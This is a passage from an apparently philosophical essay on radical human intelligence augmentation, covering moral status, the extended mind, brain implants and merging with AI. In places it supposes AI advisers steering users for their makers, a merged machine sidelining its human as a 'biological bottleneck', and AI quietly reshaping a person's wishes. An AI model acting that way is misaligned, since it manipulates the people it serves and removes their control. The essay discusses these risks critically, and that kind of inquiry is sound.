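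On Lindemann's view, the loss could begin earlier. At step 3, Nora's husband could still hold on to the teacher whose first class went badly, but he would probably misunderstand the rest of her. He might insist that she was still the same Nora underneath, as those parents insist about their daughter. Friends at her own level could understand her new life but wouldn't have known her before it.

The man with dementia needs other people to keep hold of who he is because he can't do it himself. Nora, by contrast, might remember her life perfectly and tell its story better than anyone. But she could also drop the parts that had come to bore her, and nobody who remembered them would understand her well enough to object.

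### Would Nora count for more than her husband?

Equal standing in a marriage may also depend on moral status, which is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person counts for more than a sheep and that no person counts for more than another. But if moral status depends on mental abilities, Nora might eventually count for more than her husband, as a person counts for more than a sheep.

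*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) begins with the claim that a sheep given the mind of a human person should gain the moral protection that persons have. Allen Buchanan doubts that augmentation could raise a person's status any further, because he treats being a person as a threshold. On the account he discusses, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. Some people do these things much better than others, but we don't give them more rights.

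Agar replies with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it, but very large ones might. A language school, for example, may put students of different ability in its intermediate class, but a student who improves enough will move up to the advanced one. All humans who have ever lived might be in the intermediate class. Their equality would then be real, but we couldn't infer Nora's status at step 3 from it.

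Persons are already supposed to be inviolable, so it isn't obvious what a higher moral status would add. McMahan, as Agar reports him, answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Many people think it could be right to sacrifice a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town, so saving some number of lives would presumably justify killing one innocent person. Saving the same number of ordinary people might not justify killing a being with a higher status.

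Buchanan's most persuasive point is that nobody can describe the ability that would bring the higher status. Agar says we should expect this, because if we really understood the reasoning involved, we could do it, at least badly, and would already have the status. He thinks we should in principle defer to sincere beings much more intelligent than we are, just as he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so. But augmented people would gain a good deal from being superior, while mathematicians gain nothing from that equation. Groups have often sincerely believed that they counted for more than others, and their sincerity was no reason to agree with them.

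Common beliefs about disability also count against Agar's view. McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but would not accept killing a human with the same mental abilities, even to save several people. He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how both beliefs can be right. But anyone who keeps the second belief can't think that human status simply rises and falls with intelligence, and so has less reason to give Nora a higher status than her husband. Brennan mentions that J. Gray has even argued that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status.

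Agar concludes that creating beings with a higher moral status than ours would be wrong, because their needs would take priority over ours and we have no duty to create them. This argument is more convincing for a being that doesn't exist yet than for Nora. She already exists, and she might ask why she should give up something good for her so that her husband's needs don't rank below hers.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan fails to answer the worry that beings with a higher status would harm ordinary people, perhaps by making it permissible to treat them in ways that are now forbidden. But Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, also rejects Agar's conclusion, as the title indicates. Suppose rescuers would now save Nora from a fire before her husband, but she had discovered a cure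 for the heart disease that would have killed him. He might be safer overall, and thousands of strangers would be.

Much would depend on how morally good the augmented people were. The philosopher David DeGrazia has imagined beings morally far better than us. A commentary on his paper, printed next to Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, suggests that such beings would solve many of our problems and wouldn't exploit us. They would presumably also understand our wish to run our own lives.

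Higher status might matter less inside the marriage than outside it. People can usually give up a right to come first, as parents do when they put their children into the lifeboat. Rescuers might have to save Nora before her husband, but she could tell them to take him first. His place would then depend on her love rather than on his rights, so some husbands would be less secure than others.

### Augmenting the whole family

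The obvious remedy is to augment Nora's husband and sister too. In the most general version of Simonton's model, the gap between a leader's intelligence and her group's is what matters. If everyone's intelligence rose by the same amount, they would understand each other as well as before. Antonakis and colleagues joke that Sheldon Cooper, the socially hopeless physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, could be a leader if he found followers clever enough to appreciate him.

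Equal intelligence would not guarantee closeness, though. Two people could reach step 3 together and find that one now cared only about music and the other only about geometry. Going up slowly might let them influence each other, as Davies pointed out, but they might still become people who would never have married each other.

Nora's husband might also feel pressure to have the operation. Suppose he has no interest in step 3 and mainly wants to grow old with his wife. Refusing could mean losing her, which gives him a powerful reason to accept. People already face a similar choice when a partner is offered a job abroad, and many of them go. But an unhappy emigrant can usually come home, whereas step 3 might be impossible to reverse, or he might no longer want to reverse it.

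The remedy is hardest on anyone who refuses. If only Nora is augmented, her sister loses one close relationship, but if the whole family is, her sister may lose them all and no longer understand the jokes at Christmas dinner. The more people accept, the more a person loses by refusing, even though nobody has forced anyone. Some Deaf people have objected to cochlear implants for children for a similar reason. An implant may help the child, but each child who grows up without sign language leaves the signing community smaller.

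Schools, jobs and public debate would gradually adjust to what augmented people could do. Families with young children would have a particular problem, because a small child can't consent to an augmentation operation. Children now catch up with their parents as they grow up, but an unaugmented child of augmented parents would not.

Augmented people could reduce the harm by slowing down for those who refused and keeping some decisions and gatherings open to them. They would probably find this tedious, and the people they did it for might find it patronising. A family could instead agree that nobody would go further than its least willing member, but that would let one person limit how intelligent everyone else could become.

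## What happens to the person when the added intelligence is a machine?

Nora and her family have not yet needed to ask what would make her more intelligent. It could be new brain tissue, but most people who hope for radical augmentation expect it to come from artificial intelligence. She could use an AI system as a tool, as she uses a dictionary. The system could work so closely with her brain that it counted as part of her mind. Or surgeons could replace some of her brain tissue with chips.

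These arrangements carry different risks. A tool might make Nora lazy, but she could put it down. A machine coupled to her mind might end up doing nearly all the thinking, and then, as with the ant attached to an outside mind, it would be doubtful whether Nora herself had become more intelligent. Chips might do the work of her brain cells perfectly and still not be conscious.

### When a tool becomes part of a mind

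In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook. A woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so part of his mind is outside his head.

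They didn't want to say that everything a person can look up belongs to her mind, so they listed what makes Otto's notebook special:

1. It is always with him, and he seldom acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were less sure about the last condition, since people pick up some of their beliefs without ever noticing.

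Suppose Nora has an AI assistant that is always with her, and she talks to it all day. She can usually reach it easily, though the inventor Ray Kurzweil complains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* (2022) that he constantly puts his phone down and forgets where. She may well trust it automatically, because people tend to accept confident advice from machines, especially when they are in a hurry. If she asks it for the notes she dictated last week, it meets the last condition too. If she asks for a new lesson plan, it doesn't, because she has never seen the plan before. So an assistant can already hold some of Nora's memories as Otto's notebook holds his, but its reasoning is much harder to count as hers.

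Clark and Chalmers also suggested that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. The lesson plan may not pass this test. If finished lesson plans began to appear in Nora's head without any effort, she might feel that they came from somebody else.

Automatic trust is the problematic condition. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote it himself, but an AI adviser can be wrong, and Erler and Müller warn that its maker could program it to steer users towards whatever suits the company. The adviser remains a tool as long as Nora checks its answers. If she stops, it comes closer to being part of her mind, but she is also less likely to notice its mistakes.

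In a 2025 article on generative AI, Clark argued that people have always built hybrid thinking systems from their brains and whatever else was available. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, agree about the past but think generative AI is different. Writing and calculators took over particular jobs such as memory and arithmetic, while an AI system can also weigh the evidence, explain it and recommend what to do. They fear a "hollowed mind", in which a person still looks productive but has lost the judgement needed to direct their tools. They propose treating the person and the machine as one system, designed so that each checks the other. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this framework.

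A machine could also help Nora stay connected to her past. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, discuss the lifelog, in which a small camera worn round the neck takes pictures throughout the day and a person or program edits them into a story. A lifelog could strengthen personal identity if identity depends on links of memory, but the benefit is less clear if identity depends on the story a person tells about herself, because software would now be producing that story. It might highlight the wedding reception and leave out the argument in the car park afterwards, which Nora regards as the real start of her marriage.

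### What implants can do now

A brain–computer interface picks up brain activity and passes it to a computer. Such devices have let paralysed people operate tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesizers and robotic arms. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. Its users are still few and are mainly people with paralysis.

In a Stanford trial published in 2023, a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. That was remarkable for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and many healthy people can type at 62. At that rate, she would need about 27 hours to dictate a 100,000-word book, which an AI system could take in almost at once. A faster AI system would not shorten the dictation, because the delay is in getting words out of the brain.

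Other implants change brain activity instead of recording it. *Deep brain stimulators* send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. According to *Superintelligence Superintimate50* (2026), newer adaptive versions mostly use machine learning to find the right settings. The program monitors a brain signal, typically a rhythm of 13–30 cycles a second in a region called the subthalamic nucleus, and learns how much stimulation each patient needs. It can adjust the pulses in under a hundredth of a second, faster than the patient could notice. So some people already have a simple form of AI acting on their brains, though it only controls symptoms and does no reasoning for them.

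Healthy people have fewer options. One company sells a headband that it says measures pupils' attention. Some Chinese schools have tried it, but researchers question its accuracy. Erler and Müller point out that it might make pupils concentrate anyway, because they know somebody is watching. Some healthy adults take stimulants such as Adderall to help them focus. There is no good evidence that any drug or device raises general intelligence in healthy adults, so nobody can sell Nora step 2. At present, the AI system on her phone would improve her work far more than any brain implant could.

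### Three views of merging

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil predicted that people would connect the neocortex, where he says we do our thinking, to computers in the 2030s. Existing implants are too slow for this, so he proposes nanobots, tiny robots that would enter the brain and link it to an outside computer. He thinks we could multiply our intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045. He compares asking what the point would be to asking somebody who has never heard music what music is worth. Even so, he says he probably wouldn't be the first to put such a device in his own brain. When Fridman suggested that technology would surpass us while "we ride along", Kurzweil agreed.

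Musk's reasons are more defensive. In a 2018 interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI. He compared our possible future to the position of gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans have pushed into small corners of the world. Neuralink's long-term aim is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", partly so that governments and large companies don't have a monopoly on it. He thought this was probably about a decade away, and said phones, computers and watches already form a "tertiary layer" on our thinking.

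The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that a merger with AI would last. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that the connection would make him superhuman in many ways for now, because people are still better than machines at many things. But he argued that both parts of a hybrid have to contribute, and that once he was no longer the smarter or more creative part, the system would treat him as a "biological bottleneck" and stop involving him.

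Fridman replied that people might be like the appendix, which has little use but is still there and consumes little energy. That may be a fair answer to the fear of being destroyed, but Musk wants people to have a say in what happens, and an appendix has none. Nora could live comfortably for decades attached to a machine that no longer took any input from her.

### How small Nora's share could become

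Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, give a way to express the worry in numbers. They call an artificial partner a "cog", and divide the thinking the cog does by the thinking the human does:

$$A^{+}=\frac{W_{\text{cog}}}{W_{\text{hum}}}$$

Nora's share of the total is then 1/(1 + *A*⁺). If the machine does nine times as much thinking as she does, her share is 10%. At 999 times, it is 0.1%. If Kurzweil is right about 2045 and her brain stays as it is, her share would be less than one part in a million.

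Fulbright and Walters describe six levels of augmentation. At level 0 the human does all the thinking, and level 1 covers calculators and ordinary software. At level 2 machines recognise patterns and speech while people make all the high-level decisions, and at levels 3 and 4 machines understand concepts and then create things with little supervision. At level 5 the human does no thinking, so it no longer makes sense to ask how much the machine has augmented the person. People outside the partnership see only the combined result, so Nora's colleagues might think she was becoming more brilliant every year even as her own contribution fell to nothing.

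The ratio is less exact than it looks, because thinking has no agreed unit. Noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question may take very little processing and be worth more than all the rest of the work. But even a valuable contribution can cause trouble if it is a small share of the work, because it may still take up most of the time. Suppose a job would take Nora 100 minutes. A machine takes over 99 minutes of it and works a thousand times faster, so it finishes its part in about six seconds. Nora still needs one minute for hers. She now does 1% of the original work but accounts for 91% of the time. A rival machine that could also do her part as well as she does would finish the job about eleven times sooner.

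So Nora could lose her place even if nobody wished her harm. Her employer might first ask her to approve only the important decisions, and later only the ones the machine had flagged. Each change would save time and might seem sensible when it was made.

### Do people still add anything?

Partnerships between people and machines often look better than they are because they are compared with the person working alone. Fulbright and Walters define success by this comparison. In a case study they describe, people solved problems 74% more accurately when they received suggestions, which came from experts standing in for the machine. The argument that Nora will be crowded out depends instead on comparing the partnership with the machine alone.

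Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together often do no better than whichever of them is better alone (cited in Piumsomboon's *Self++*, 2026). On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

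A competent person who overrules a more accurate machine can make the results worse. Suppose the machine answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and Nora would answer 80. If she overrules it on ten questions picked at random, the pair will average 93.5. If she could tell where it was likely to be wrong, and her ten included all five of its mistakes, they would average 98. Nora therefore adds something only if she knows when to trust the machine, which is a different skill from answering the questions well. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly point out that people can hand over the right number of decisions and still do badly because they hand over the wrong ones.

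The experiments in the review used older AI systems than today's. As machines improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, human involvement will make more decisions worse. But it may not hold everywhere. Piumsomboon cites research showing that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, so designers might improve the results by building machines that show people when to doubt them.

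People can also learn from a machine. Kurzweil mentions the Go champion Lee Sedol, who quit the game because machines had far surpassed him. Other professionals kept playing, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that their moves improved after superhuman Go programs appeared. A player who learns this way keeps the benefit when the program is off. Such learning is an augmentation by the definition used here, but copying the program's moves is not.

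### A small part can be in charge

Someone who writes with a machine is the author if the result depends on what she cares about, however much of the computation the machine does. Suppose Nora finishes her book with a machine that does 99.9% of the work. She chooses the subject, rejects three drafts because the mother in them is too kind, and insists on an ending the machine advised against. She could reasonably call it her book. She couldn't if she had typed a one-line request and accepted the first result, although the machine's share of the work might be about the same.

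The human brain gives some reason to think that a person could remain recognisably human after gaining a much larger machine intelligence. The hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour, weighs about four grams, or 0.3% of the brain. When it registers hunger, the rest of the brain can spend hours planning a meal. Most of that planning happens in the far larger cortex, yet people don't generally think the cortex has displaced the person who was hungry. Musk's phrase "tertiary layer" fits this picture. The old drives are the first layer, the cortex that serves them is the second, and the machine would be a third serving both.

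But the cortex doesn't always serve the older drives as they evolved to be served. People use contraception, go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy. A more intelligent layer can satisfy part of a drive and ignore the rest, or override it for the sake of something else, and a machine might do the same with Nora's wishes.

The cortex also evolved in the same body as the hypothalamus, and both die if that body starves. A machine could keep running without Nora, and it might have goals of its own or belong to a company that does. A small part can direct a much larger one as long as the larger part keeps taking its aims from the smaller. Evolution arranged this in the brain, though imperfectly, but a machine's designers would have to arrange it themselves.

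### If the machine shapes what she wants

Even a machine that took all its aims from Nora might influence those aims. A Dutch man who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for the songs of Johnny Cash, whom he had never particularly liked. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. His doctors had not intended this, but while the device was on, he sincerely wanted to hear Cash.

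A machine can do something similar without electrodes. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss a proposal, called *System 0*, that AI increasingly filters what people notice before they begin to think about it. A recommendation system learns what Nora tends to choose and selects what to show her next, which affects her future choices. She might feel that she chose each novel freely, even though the machine had selected the twenty she chose from. The proposal has no direct experimental support yet, but this kind of filtering is common online.

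Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to show why a larger machine can't make a person better able to consent. The model assumes that only the user's brain can do the thinking that makes her consent valid. If Φ is the brain's capacity, the information it exchanges with the machine can't exceed Φ. Valid consent *I* depends on the brain's capacity and on that exchange, and increases with both, so it has an upper limit:

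$$I\le g(\Phi,\Phi)$$

The formula doesn't include the size of the machine. If the machine makes a thousand decisions a second, Nora can approve only a few of them, and something has to choose which ones reach her. If the machine makes that choice, she may control very little.

Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue as well as a machine. In the model, this tissue counts as part of the user's brain and raises the limit, but the risk to her identity grows with the amount added. The model assigns no identity risk to the machine, which is hard to accept if the machine does 99.9% of her thinking. The model also rests on the assumption that a machine can't be part of the mind that consents, whereas Clark and Chalmers would say that it can under the right conditions.

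Piumsomboon proposes designing the system to show its aims and uncertainty, adapt its help as the user's abilities change, and let her approve, dispute or overrule what it does. These rules would protect Nora from being tricked or pressured, but they would protect her less well if the machine had gradually changed what she approves of, because she would then have no wish to overrule it.

Philosophers have suggested two kinds of AI adviser that might be safer. One tells Nora what follows from the values she has stated. It has less scope to change her values, but when she is sixty it might still hold her to the ones she listed at forty. The other asks her questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusions to her. Her values could then develop, but the questions could strongly influence what she concludes.

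Nora could also check for herself. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the machine's suggestions, but a close match wouldn't show which had influenced the other. She would learn more by switching the machine off for a while. If she spent a month of each year disconnected and her old wishes came back, as the Dutch patient's musical tastes did, she would know that the machine had been maintaining the new ones. If they didn't come back, she would learn less, because the machine might have taught her something or trained her. She would then need some other record of what she used to want, such as her sister's memory or a diary that the machine had never edited.

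### Would chips be conscious?

Schneider also worries that chips might not support consciousness, which is a separate question from whether Nora would survive as the same individual. The argument for gradually replacing a brain assumed that silicon can support consciousness, but nobody knows whether it can. In Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, a 2020 interview, Schneider describes an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If chips can't support consciousness, each replacement could "diminish or end" the customer's conscious life. The result might still answer to Nora's name and mark her pupils' essays without being conscious or able to enjoy the novels.

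Consciousness might then set a "design ceiling" on how far people could augment themselves. AI systems would have no such ceiling, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be conscious. The ceiling would apply only to replacing the parts of the brain that produce conscious experience. A chip that replaced tissue elsewhere, or a machine outside the skull, might leave consciousness intact.

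Many supporters of merging think of the mind as a program that could run equally well on a brain or a computer. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, while a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. A supporter could reply that the mind is the *running* of the program, which does both. This seems to answer the objection, but it doesn't show that running the right program makes anything conscious.

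Schneider has proposed a test of whether silicon can support consciousness. If patients receive chips in place of brain tissue that supports consciousness, doctors can ask them whether anything has disappeared from their experience. A patient with a chip in her visual system might report that she could no longer see the left half of the room. If no kind of chip ever worked, that would be some evidence that silicon is the wrong material.

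The test is better at detecting failure than success. A patient's report that she sees red depends on signals travelling from one part of her brain to another. If a chip sent exactly the signals the old tissue sent, she would say that she saw red whether or not she did. Yampolskiy's suggestion of showing a machine a new optical illusion and asking what it sees has a similar weakness. Chalmers has offered a reason not to worry. If experience faded as chips replaced a woman's neurons, she would at some stage sincerely describe a bright red tomato while seeing only a faint pink one, even though her reasoning was sound. He finds this hard to believe. People with some kinds of brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind, so people can be wrong about their own experience, but these patients' reasoning is usually impaired too, unlike that of the woman in Chalmers's example.

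Schneider herself would use only slow biological enhancements, though she might risk some chips if she had a month to live. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require that customers be told about the dispute over personal identity before they buy, much as many American hospitals require patients to meet a counsellor before genetic testing.

The safest place for Nora's machine depends on whether she is more afraid of losing consciousness or of being left out of the thinking. If she keeps it outside her skull, her own neurons will go on producing her experience, but the connection will be slow and there will be more reason to let the machine work without her. Chips deep inside her brain might let her take part in much more of the thinking, but she might no longer be conscious.

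### What patients say

People who already live with brain implants can describe how it feels. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported interviews with 29 people who had received deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. The patients moved much better after the operation, but about two-thirds said they felt strange or unlike themselves. In contrast, some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have told Sanneke de Haan and colleagues that they felt more like themselves once the treatment had freed them from their compulsions.

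It is hard to know how much of this comes from the device. The Parkinson's patients also had a worsening disease, often took less medication after surgery, and had to get used to milder symptoms, which can unsettle a marriage in which one partner has become the other's carer. A doctor chose the settings on their stimulators, whereas an adaptive stimulator changes its own settings from moment to moment, so a patient might find it harder to tell which of her moods came from the machine. But if it gives only as much stimulation as she needs, she may have fewer odd moods to explain.

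The case most like Nora's involves a device that only gave advice. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues describe an Australian woman with severe epilepsy who joined a trial of an implant that monitored her brain and warned her when a seizure was likely. The warnings gave her time to take medicine, and she became confident enough to do things she had long avoided. She came to feel that the device was part of her, and if Clark and Chalmers are right, perhaps it was. Turner and Schneider suggest that someone in this position doesn't really depend on an outside device, because the device is part of her own mind. But the company ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant against her wishes. She said she had lost a part of herself.
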